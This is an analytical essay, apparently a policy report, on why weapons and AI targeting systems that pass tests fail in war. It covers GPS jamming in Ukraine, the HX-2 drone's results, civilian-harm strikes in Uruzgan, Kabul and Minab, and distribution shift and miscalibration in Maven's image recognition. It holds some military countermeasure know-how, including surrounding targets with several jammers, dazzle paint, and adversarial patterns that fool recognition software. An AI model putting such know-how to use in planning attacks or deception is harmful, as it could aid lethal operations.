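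The target in a demonstration either does nothing to defend itself or does what the organisers planned, whereas an enemy in a war can learn from each use of a weapon. *Ukranian Drones* (Chivers, 2025) describes a Russian intelligence report based on dissecting a damaged Bumblebee attack drone. A new weapon may therefore perform best in its first weeks, when buyers are forming an opinion of it.

### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

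Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself using GPS and a sensor that tracks its motion. In early 2014, the US Army ran the initial operational test of a new version in Arizona, which included GPS jamming. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the shell met its ten-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming. The median miss was two metres, and reliability was 97 percent against a requirement of 90. The Army approved full production that June.

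In early 2023, more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. Within months the rate was below 10 percent, and the assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports that the monthly rate of confirmed hits fell from a peak of 55 percent to 6 percent in August 2023, while the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. The low figures are imprecise because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and often nobody saw where they landed. But the United States considered the problem serious enough to stop sending the shells.

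Pooling equal numbers of shots from the best month and from August would give a hit rate of about 30 percent, a poor guide to either month.

The hit rate of the JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb, declined less steeply. The weapon surprised Russian forces in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Ukraine received a more resistant version in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60 percent for much of the year.

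*Jamming JDAM*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes one way an enemy can adapt to a receiver that resists jamming. The receiver can detect the direction of a jamming signal and ignore that part of the sky, as long as it still receives signals from at least four satellites elsewhere. The enemy can respond by placing several jammers around the target. A test against one jammer would therefore overstate how well the receiver resists jamming.

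The GBU-39, a small glide bomb, performed best in the Ukrainian assessments, hitting its target nearly 90 percent of the time. But Ukraine first received it in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024, so Russia had less than six months to respond. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

### What a test with jamming could have found

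Some systems that failed in Ukraine had weaknesses that a single jammer on a test range would have exposed. The X2, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, used fixed radio frequencies because Skydio had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. Russian jammers cut its link to the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper based on dozens of interviews and published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, reports that Skydio's team had warned of the problem beforehand.

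Ukrainian troops also found that Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Anduril, struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Anduril's Altius drone crashed twice in US Air Force tests in November 2025, with no enemy involved. Anduril told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. That total combines tests, demonstrations and deployments, so it gives little indication of how Altius copes with jamming, and it doesn't cover Ghost.

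Shield AI, another American company, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance drone under harder conditions in 2024. The drone flew successfully on a Ukrainian range against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. One mission with the company's engineers on hand can't establish a success rate, but the range trial did at least rule out a weakness like the X2's.

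Excalibur is a harder case because it had passed a test with jamming. DOT&E's public report does not describe the jammers, which may have been too weak or may have roughly matched what Russia had in 2014. Ukraine may also have fired older versions of the shell. A tougher test could have measured how strong a jamming signal the shell could withstand, and that measurement would have stayed useful for longer than a passing result. But no test could have predicted how many jammers Russia would place along the front nine years later.

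### Helsing's HX-2

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a loitering munition with software that recognises and tracks targets. Helsing (2026) reports hit rates at or close to 100 percent in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

Early reports from Ukraine were much worse. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026) reports take-off problems, missing AI components and jamming that cut the operators' links, citing a German military presentation from November 2025 and several people familiar with the matter. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* adds that only a quarter of the drones in one front-line test launched, and that a Ukrainian document recorded hits in five of 14 cases.

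Helsing denied that many drones had failed at take-off and said the unit that tested them had asked for over 1,000 more. Germany's Defence Ministry told Kyiv Post that its leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* reports that officials and company representatives also argued that the five hits in 14 came from an earlier configuration.

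Russia was responsible for only some of these failures. Defence24 attributes the low hit rate to jamming, while Militarnyi lists mostly technical causes, such as unstable video and limited ability to pick out targets. Both may be partly right, since jamming can disrupt video. Mechanical faults in the catapult reportedly caused the failed launches, and ordinary soldiers could have discovered those faults on a range in Germany.

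Later results were better. American and British troops hit 15 of 17 targets under jamming during an exercise in Lithuania in April and May 2026, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said about 80 percent of the drones they launched were successful. In October, Helsing claimed a "100% strike rate" for three weeks of tests in Portugal with satellite navigation jammed, according to Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026).

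| Setting | Reported result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, early use | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| Exercise in Lithuania, with jamming | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |
| 59th Brigade, Ukraine | About 80% of launches | Number of launches not given |
| Tests in Portugal, with jamming | 100% | Number of attempts not given |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime. The Lithuanian exercise was also easier in one respect, because nobody there had spent months working out how to stop an HX-2.

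Germany's own trials in November 2026 add little. They covered only the final approach and the warhead. The HX-2 and Stark's Virtus both passed, although the Virtus had missed all four of its targets a year earlier. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates.

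### "Combat-proven"

In June 2026, a Ukrainian outlet called the HX-2 drone "Ukraine-proven" in Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. The next month, DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) quoted Helsing as saying that too few had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. In October, an industry source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year, but gave no hit rate.

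The value of the label "combat-proven" depends on who the opponent was. Excalibur was combat-proven before its 2014 test. DOT&E had reviewed Army reports that earlier versions worked well in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the enemy there could not jam GPS as Russia can.

Results depend on the date and the sector of the front. The JDAM's results, for example, were very different in February and July of the same year. According to CSIS, some Russian jammers protect only a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so a drone that reliably hits trucks on a country road may still fail against a command post nearby.

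From 1 to 24 October 2025, Ukraine intercepted 14 of 78 Russian Iskander-type ballistic missiles, according to RUSI's *Iskander*. Six of the 14 interceptions came on a single day, when Russia launched 11 missiles. RUSI found that Ukraine often stopped either all the missiles in an attack or none, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in the next attack.

The denominator of a hit rate is the easiest part to manipulate, even unintentionally. If a unit hits with 80 percent of the drones it launches, but only a quarter of the drones it sets up actually launch, it hits with 20 percent of those it sets up. The 80 percent and one-quarter figures come from different HX-2 tests, so 20 percent is not an estimate for any real unit. Crews also choose when to fly. The HX-2 crew that DW visited picked a day with a good forecast, struggled to start the motor, and had to abort when clouds moved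 in. They later hit a truck in better weather. A count that leaves out aborted missions would include only the second flight.

A buyer cannot tell from combat use or repeat orders how long a weapon will keep working against an enemy who has captured one. Combat use does show that soldiers can operate the weapon near the front, and repeat orders suggest that they find it worth the effort.

### Updates from the front

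Fast updates kept several of these weapons useful. The JDAM fix arrived about three months after the kit's first use. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, a new drone that can resist jamming and navigate without GPS. A Ukrainian sergeant told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, did poorly at first but hit more than half its targets around Pokrovsk after the company responded to feedback.

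Updates do not always come quickly. A senior American official told The Washington Post that manufacturers sometimes delivered solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained of bureaucracy and said Washington had not responded to their feedback about Excalibur.

An update can also introduce a new fault. Suppose the enemy paints white stripes on its military trucks, and developers retrain a drone to recognise them. The new version might then mistake a civilian lorry with bold white stripes for a military truck. Testing it only on pictures of striped military trucks would not reveal this mistake, but retesting it on old pictures of civilian traffic might, and would take little time.

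Documented cases of an update making a drone in Ukraine perform worse are hard to find. That is only weakly reassuring, because a drone lost behind enemy lines leaves little evidence of whether a jammer or a software fault brought it down.

Both late and rushed changes to Patriot have contributed to deaths. The corrected clock software reached Dhahran a day too late in 1991, and the hastily introduced standby procedure contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The more harm an update could do, the more testing it needs. If jamming already stops nine drones in ten, a hurried fix to the radio link can hardly lower the hit rate much, but a hurried change to how the software chooses targets could kill the wrong people.

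### Drones that finish the attack alone

Learned terminal guidance is the most important recent answer to jamming. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of a target and selects the target on the screen. Software trained on images then tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot said of a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

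CSIS reports that such guidance raises the success rate from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. The figures come from interviews rather than flight logs. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the systems. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen part of a tank.

The size of the improvement depends on the pilot. In a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units piloting small attack drones by hand were hitting 30 to 50 percent of their targets in 2024, and new pilots as few as 10 percent. Reaching 75 percent would nearly double the success rate of a unit that had been hitting 40 percent, while a novice's rate might rise sevenfold. The success rate also depends on when counting starts. If a third of drones are lost before the pilot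 can select a target, a 75 percent success rate after that point means only half of all launches succeed.

Technicians who work with these weapons told Chivers that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. This is compatible with CSIS's figures, because a skilled pilot with a clear signal may outperform the software, while the software will easily outperform a pilot with no signal. Chivers also watched a developer's test in which a drone repeatedly locked onto a moving car and chased it down. The car was alone in open fields, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way.

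The best evidence that the technology is useful in war is how much Ukraine uses it. Ukrainian forces used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in about three months of 2026, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The defence source for these figures gave no hit rate.

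### Paint, tyres and decoys

Russia has started to target weaknesses in the software as well as in the radio link. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Russian trucks that appeared around May 2026 with zebra stripes and swirls of white paint. Russia had earlier laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and a US Central Command technologist confirmed that many computer-vision models had difficulty recognising bombers covered this way as aircraft.

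In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that striped paint on Russian trucks confuses the drones because the trucks no longer look like those in the software's training images. He expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. Russia can then repaint the trucks. Testers could have tried stripes before the war, but not every possible pattern.

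How well the paint works is still unclear. Infrared cameras may see through it, and people can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. The paint should matter most when software is searching for targets by itself. Once a pilot has selected a truck, the software only has to follow it, and bold stripes might even make that easier.

Decoys give the drone a false target to hit. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for target-recognition software, but also says AI can tell them from real targets if developers keep retraining it on recent data. CSIS gives no error rate for either claim. If a pilot mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one and selects it, good terminal guidance will steer the drone into the decoy, and a unit that counts impacts will record the hit as a success.

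## Targeting errors in drone and missile strikes

A weapon can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill the wrong people. Demonstrations rarely reveal this failure, because the organisers choose the target and measure how close the weapon comes to it. When Predators fired 16 Hellfire missiles at old tank hulks in 2001, nobody had to determine whether the targets were hostile.

In a war, someone has to choose the target first, and a more accurate weapon does not correct a bad choice. Suppose planners pick 1,000 targets and mistakenly include ten civilian buildings. A missile that hits 80 percent of the time will strike about eight of those buildings, and one that hits 98 percent will strike nearly all ten.

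### From detection to strike

Military manuals divide the process in different ways, but most strikes go through five steps:

| Step | In a war | In a typical demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor or an analyst picks out a vehicle or building | Crews search an area that they know contains a target |
| Identification | Someone decides what the object is and who is using it | Everything that looks like a target is one |
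| Checking | Staff compare intelligence sources, consult the list of protected sites and look for civilians nearby | Usually none |
| Approval | A commander decides whether the attack is lawful and worthwhile | A safety officer confirms that the range is clear |
| Strike | The weapon travels to the chosen point | The same, and the organisers score it |

American forces had strengthened the middle steps of targeting in recent years. Human Rights Watch (2026) mentions that they used several intelligence sources, had teams advise on the civilians in an area, and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving it. A demonstration of a drone or missile tests almost none of these measures.

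The steps can take minutes or years. A drone crew that notices a suspicious car may go through all five in an afternoon. For a *deliberate target*, which planners select in advance, the identification may be a decade old by the time the missile hits. People misread live video in the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes, while the strike at Minab, in Iran, relied on an old record.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

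On 21 February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada spent more than three hours watching three vehicles carrying villagers, including women and children, through Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The commander of American special forces in the area feared that the convoy was bringing Taliban fighters to attack them. Army helicopters attacked the convoy based on the Predator crew's reports.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's inquiry, put the death toll at up to 23. According to a 2011 Los Angeles Times reconstruction, the Americans counted 15 or 16 men dead, while village elders counted 23 dead, including two small boys.

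The crew treated ambiguous details as signs of hostility. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as evidence that they were Taliban. Video analysts in Florida reported one or two children, but the crew questioned the report, and later messages referred to adolescents instead. Before the strike, the crew passed on a count of 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children.

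McHale blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting" and command posts that failed to analyse the information they received. By the time of the attack, the convoy was heading away from the special forces, which should have made someone question the original theory.

The error was partly due to the camera, whose video did not reliably show a person's age or sex. But the analysts in Florida had seen signs of children in the same video. A sharper picture would have made it harder for the crew to dispute what the analysts saw, though the crew would still have been looking mainly for fighters.

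### Kabul, August 2021

The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Expecting another attack, a strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla by drone for about eight hours on 29 August. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. A Hellfire missile hit the car in his family's courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026).

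Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. He also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time.

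White Corollas are common in Kabul, and many innocent errands look suspicious from above, so harmless matches could easily outnumber real threats, as with Patriot's alarms over Iraq. Further clues from the eight hours of watching would help only if they were independent, but the same people interpreted each one with the same theory in mind.

The bias continued after the strike. The military at first cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had contained explosives, but a gas tank in the courtyard was a more likely cause. A team that judges its own strikes this way will overestimate how often it is right.

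Other crews have made similar mistakes. Pentagon casualty files obtained by The New York Times describe a 2015 strike in Ramadi, Iraq, on a building into which a man had dragged an "unknown heavy object" that a military review later found was a child.

### Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Amnesty International USA identified the weapon using video, satellite images and photographs of fragments. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. US forces had been attacking a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school, and officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

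President Donald Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike on the school, then conceded in July that a mistake was possible. The Pentagon has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence leaves little doubt that the United States was responsible. The number of missiles is less certain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three struck the compound, while Bloomberg reported that two hit the school and its grounds.

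The research group Airwars produced the best-documented death toll. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and put the total at between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The local prosecutor's final count was 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

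The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. In October, Bloomberg reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect a release before the midterm elections on 3 November. News outlets have not reported a release since. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

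The accounts of the Minab school strike agree that the target data was old. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 there was a fence between them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The school was also easy to find online. The title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* indicates that it had a lively website.

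An American analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the record. An American official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the people developing targets never learned of it.

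The Decoder also cites a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Newer imagery might have helped, but someone could have found the mistake by looking at the old imagery and asking what the building was.

The most serious allegation is that commanders knew the data was unreliable. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that three sources told CNN senior officers bypassed warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The warnings were built into the software that staff used to develop targets. Nobody has said publicly how many records carried one. If most did, the warning gave staff no reason to look at this building first.

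Analysts were under pressure to supply targets quickly and updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, according to Yuan (2026), who summarised CNN's findings for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That order was sensible, but planners could usually have delayed strikes on lower-priority fixed sites until analysts had checked them, unless the planners thought surprise on the first morning was worth the risk.

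The military also had fewer people to catch the mistake. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that staff cuts had stopped an office from updating no-strike lists that were already known to be out of date. These lists name schools, hospitals and other protected sites. The Intercept (2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. An optional procedure called *target vetting* checks the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for the school.

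A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the strike was a war crime, and concluded that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. It uses AI to flag objects of interest, and analysts are responsible for checking its labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Staff can also use it to rank targets and match them with weapons. The system uses Anthropic's language model Claude, which can summarise documents.

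*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said they relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because planners had prepared many of them earlier. Still, Bloomberg found that staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past wars.

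Reports conflict on Maven's part in the Minab strike:

- Former officers and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was probably on a list compiled over decades.
- heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays a claim that Maven took over the building's wrong classification from the database.
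- Officials involved in the unpublished inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

The Bloomberg account comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline goes well beyond the findings, since the investigators also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

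The accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. The wrong record existed long before the war, and Maven may simply have passed it on faster than people could check it. None of the accounts describes Maven misidentifying an image of a school as a naval base. Maven may also have raised the site's priority, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

The expectation that Maven would catch stale data is the most worrying detail. If reviewers think the software checks the records, and the company thinks the reviewers do, nobody checks them. Palantir later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that the military had wanted a check that Maven was not providing, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

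### Which tests would have caught the errors

The three strikes had different mixtures of causes:

| Strike | Sensor or software | Data | People and tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Video did not reliably show age or sex | Little firm information about the passengers | The crew played down signs of children, and command posts did not challenge it |
| Kabul | A child was visible but easy to miss | A description that fitted many cars | Confirmation bias and poor communication, days after a deadly attack |
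| Minab | No known sensor fault; Maven's role disputed | An outdated record and a note in an unconnected tool | Warnings reportedly bypassed, few reviewers and over 1,000 targets in a day |

A flight test of the Tomahawk could not have exposed the Minab error, because the missile would have passed the test by flying to the coordinates it was given. The measures that DOT&E stressed in Predator's operational test did not include how often a crew would mistake a family for a group of fighters.

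The Pentagon organises operational tests around individual programs, so the legal requirement for realistic combat conditions may not catch such mistakes. At Minab, the missile, the database and Maven were separate systems, and people who belonged to none of them passed the fatal error from one to another. A tester could have approved each system without seeing what happened when people rushed an old record through all three.

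GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in the target database in 2020, according to The Decoder. That audit came closer than any published test to exposing the problem. It gave commanders a reason to recheck the records, even without predicting which building would be misidentified.

### Planting errors on purpose

An end-to-end test would run the whole process up to launch, with some wrong targets hidden among the right ones. For fixed targets, testers could alter a few dozen records in a copy of the target database. One might describe a barracks that has since become a clinic. Testers could vary where the evidence of the change appears, whether in a recent satellite image, in a note in another tool or only on a public website, to learn which kinds of evidence the staff miss. The copy must stay separate from the real database, or a planted error could eventually become a real target.

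For moving targets, the testers would need a range and many actors. Some would play armed groups, and others families travelling in convoy, farmers carrying long tools or men loading water into a car. A drone crew, remote video analysts and a commander would communicate over their usual channels, with the usual delays. The testers might feed them an intelligence tip that matches a civilian car, to see whether anyone challenges it.

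The regular staff should review the targets at wartime speed, without knowing how many are false. Testers would count the false targets that the staff approved and note where the staff caught the others. They would also count the real targets that the staff rejected, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by approving nothing. Running the test at 100 targets a day and again at 1,000 would measure how much tempo affects the results, and running it with and without Maven would measure the effect of the software.

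The results could feed a simple estimate:

expected wrong targets approved = N × s × m

Here N is the number of targets, s is the share of records that are wrong and m is the chance that the staff miss a wrong one. If 1 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong and the staff have a 20 percent chance of missing each wrong one, they would approve two wrong targets on average. Planted errors can measure only m. They have to be varied, because dozens of versions of the same converted barracks would give little more information than one.

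Estimating s requires checking real records. Even if a random sample of 299 contained no errors, the zero-failure rule would still allow up to ten wrong targets in 1,000, so it would be better to check the whole list. If each record took half an hour, 30 analysts could check 1,000 in about two working days. Some records would take much longer, but the task is small compared with planning a war.

People who know they are in such a test may look harder than usual, and the testers can only plant the kinds of error they think of. Airport security partly solves the first problem with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts and tells the screeners afterwards. Planting errors in a live target list would be far too dangerous, but long exercises with only a few planted errors would give staff time to return to their normal habits.

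Tests would also have to include commanders. At Minab, the database reportedly gave the right warning, so it would have passed a test that ended when the warning appeared on the screen.

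## Why test results for learned systems may not carry over to use

An exercise with planted errors could measure how often reviewers using Maven approve a wrong target, but only for the kinds of images and records in the exercise. For learned systems such as Maven's image-recognition software, it is especially hard to predict which new conditions will cause errors.

### What engineers can read

The British board of inquiry could tell that Patriot's rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad because engineers had written those rules down. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, points out that engineers can trace how an older system like Patriot reached a given output, even if only after an accident.

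The code of a program trained to find rocket launchers in satellite pictures consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. The numbers it multiplies by, often many millions of them, come from training. An engineer could print out every one and still not learn whether the program will mistake a timber lorry for a launcher, because no single number stands for "launcher" or "lorry". Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the program's answer. They help explain a mistake that someone has already noticed, but are much less useful for finding new ones.

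Developers therefore rely on tests. They usually set aside some of their labelled pictures, train the program on the rest and count how many of the set-aside pictures it gets right. The result is a fair estimate of how well the program will do on other pictures from the same source. This estimate can be too high if the pictures are frames from drone video and the developers split them at random, because nearly identical frames will end up in both groups.

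### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an example in 2021, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program did well with a sensor used to detect a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. With a second sensor, used to detect several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which caused the drop.

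Maven's image-recognition software, later part of the system used in the Iran war, was first deployed in Somalia. More than half of its detections there were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 percent rate in the Philippines. They also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

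In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, while human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the weaker results outside deserts to training data consisting largely of desert scenes.

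These figures are old for a system that developers keep retraining, and they don't form a trend because they seem to measure different things. The Somalia figure is the share of detections that were wrong, while the 2024 figures seem to be the share of real objects that Maven or the analysts identified. A program that marks every object as a tank will find all the tanks, but it will be wrong about everything else it marks.

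The mix of conditions in a test can change the result even if the software stays the same. Suppose a program is right on 70 percent of desert pictures and 30 percent of snowy ones:

- If 95 percent of the test pictures show desert: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 30 = 68 percent
- If 80 percent of the pictures in use show snow: 0.20 × 70 + 0.80 × 30 = 38 percent

Before sending the program north, a buyer can work out the second figure from the separate rates but not from the 68 percent alone.

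Developers can sometimes correct for a shift quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that Maven's models were a poor fit for Ukraine early in 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had the models retrained overnight. By May, Kraus reports, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, sending 267 on its busiest day. But the column was an unusually good source of pictures. Chinese or Russian air-defence missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle, so developers often add artificial images to the training data. If they also test on artificial images, they won't find out how the program handles real ones.

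More recently, the Maven team tried to put target recognition on drones by adapting models built for satellite images and training them on a large collection of data about Chinese ships. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and in the summer of 2025 officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson judged in March 2026 that target recognition on these drones "has not been successful". She blames bureaucratic infighting and software that was late and difficult to fit to many kinds of drone, so accuracy was only part of the problem.

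Such software can be useful despite its lower success rate, because it may find things that analysts miss. According to Kraus, during one raid a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. If analysts find 84 percent of objects and software finds 60 percent, and their misses are independent, together they will miss 6.4 percent (0.16 × 0.40). If the software finds nothing that the analysts missed, together they will still miss 16 percent. Testers can't distinguish these cases from separate scores for people and software, so they would have to score the two working together.

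### Accidental cues

Training reinforces the use of any feature that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to the target. Suppose that 95 percent of the launchers in a set of training pictures are parked on concrete pads, and that none of the other pictures contains a pad. A program that detects only concrete will find 95 percent of the launchers in the pictures set aside for testing, with no false alarms. In the field, it will miss every launcher that the enemy hides under trees and mark every empty pad as a launcher.

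Something similar may have contributed to the drop in Maven's success rate in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have come to depend partly on the ground. But they might also have had trouble with shade or with leaves covering part of a person, and the published success rates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Testers can check whether a program relies on background cues, such as the concrete pad under a launcher. They can paste the same launcher onto sand, grass and asphalt, or erase it from the picture and see whether the program still reports one. These tests take little time, but thinking to run them is hard because people tend to notice the launcher and ignore the pad.

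### Misplaced confidence

Most recognition programs give each answer a confidence score. These scores worried Simpson more than the low accuracy did, because the program that was right about 25 percent of the time reported 90 percent confidence. An analyst who relied on the scores would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections and get about 75. Simpson blamed the training data.

Such a score can be high for an object unlike anything in the training data because of how many programs calculate it. The program gives the picture a number for each category it has, then converts the numbers into shares that add up to 100 percent:

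confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over all categories)

Here zᵢ is the number for category i. Suppose the categories are launcher, tank and truck, and a picture of a combine harvester gets 5, 2 and 1. The confidence in "launcher" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 94 percent. The calculation compares the number for "launcher" only with those for "tank" and "truck", since "harvester" isn't an option.

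Testers can check whether confidence scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of the answers given 90 percent confidence are right. Developers can then adjust the scores, but the adjustment may fail under new conditions, as the recognition does. Rejecting every detection below 80 percent confidence would have removed few of the Air Force program's errors if most of its wrong answers scored around 90 percent.

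ARI argues that neither operators nor the systems themselves can be relied on to notice such failures in real time, which is too pessimistic for some uses. An analyst with a clear picture and a minute to look at it can see that a harvester is not a launcher, and developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, though it will miss some. ARI's argument is stronger when people review quickly. According to Kraus, one officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe approving Maven's detections in rapid succession.

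### Deceiving the sensor

The striped trucks and inflatable tanks in Ukraine are attempts to deceive recognition software without necessarily knowing much about it. An enemy who captures a drone and extracts its software can design a more effective disguise. The enemy can calculate how a small change to each part of a picture would alter the software's score for "tank", make the changes that lower the score most, and repeat until the software no longer reports a tank. The enemy can then put the resulting pattern on real tanks. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign.

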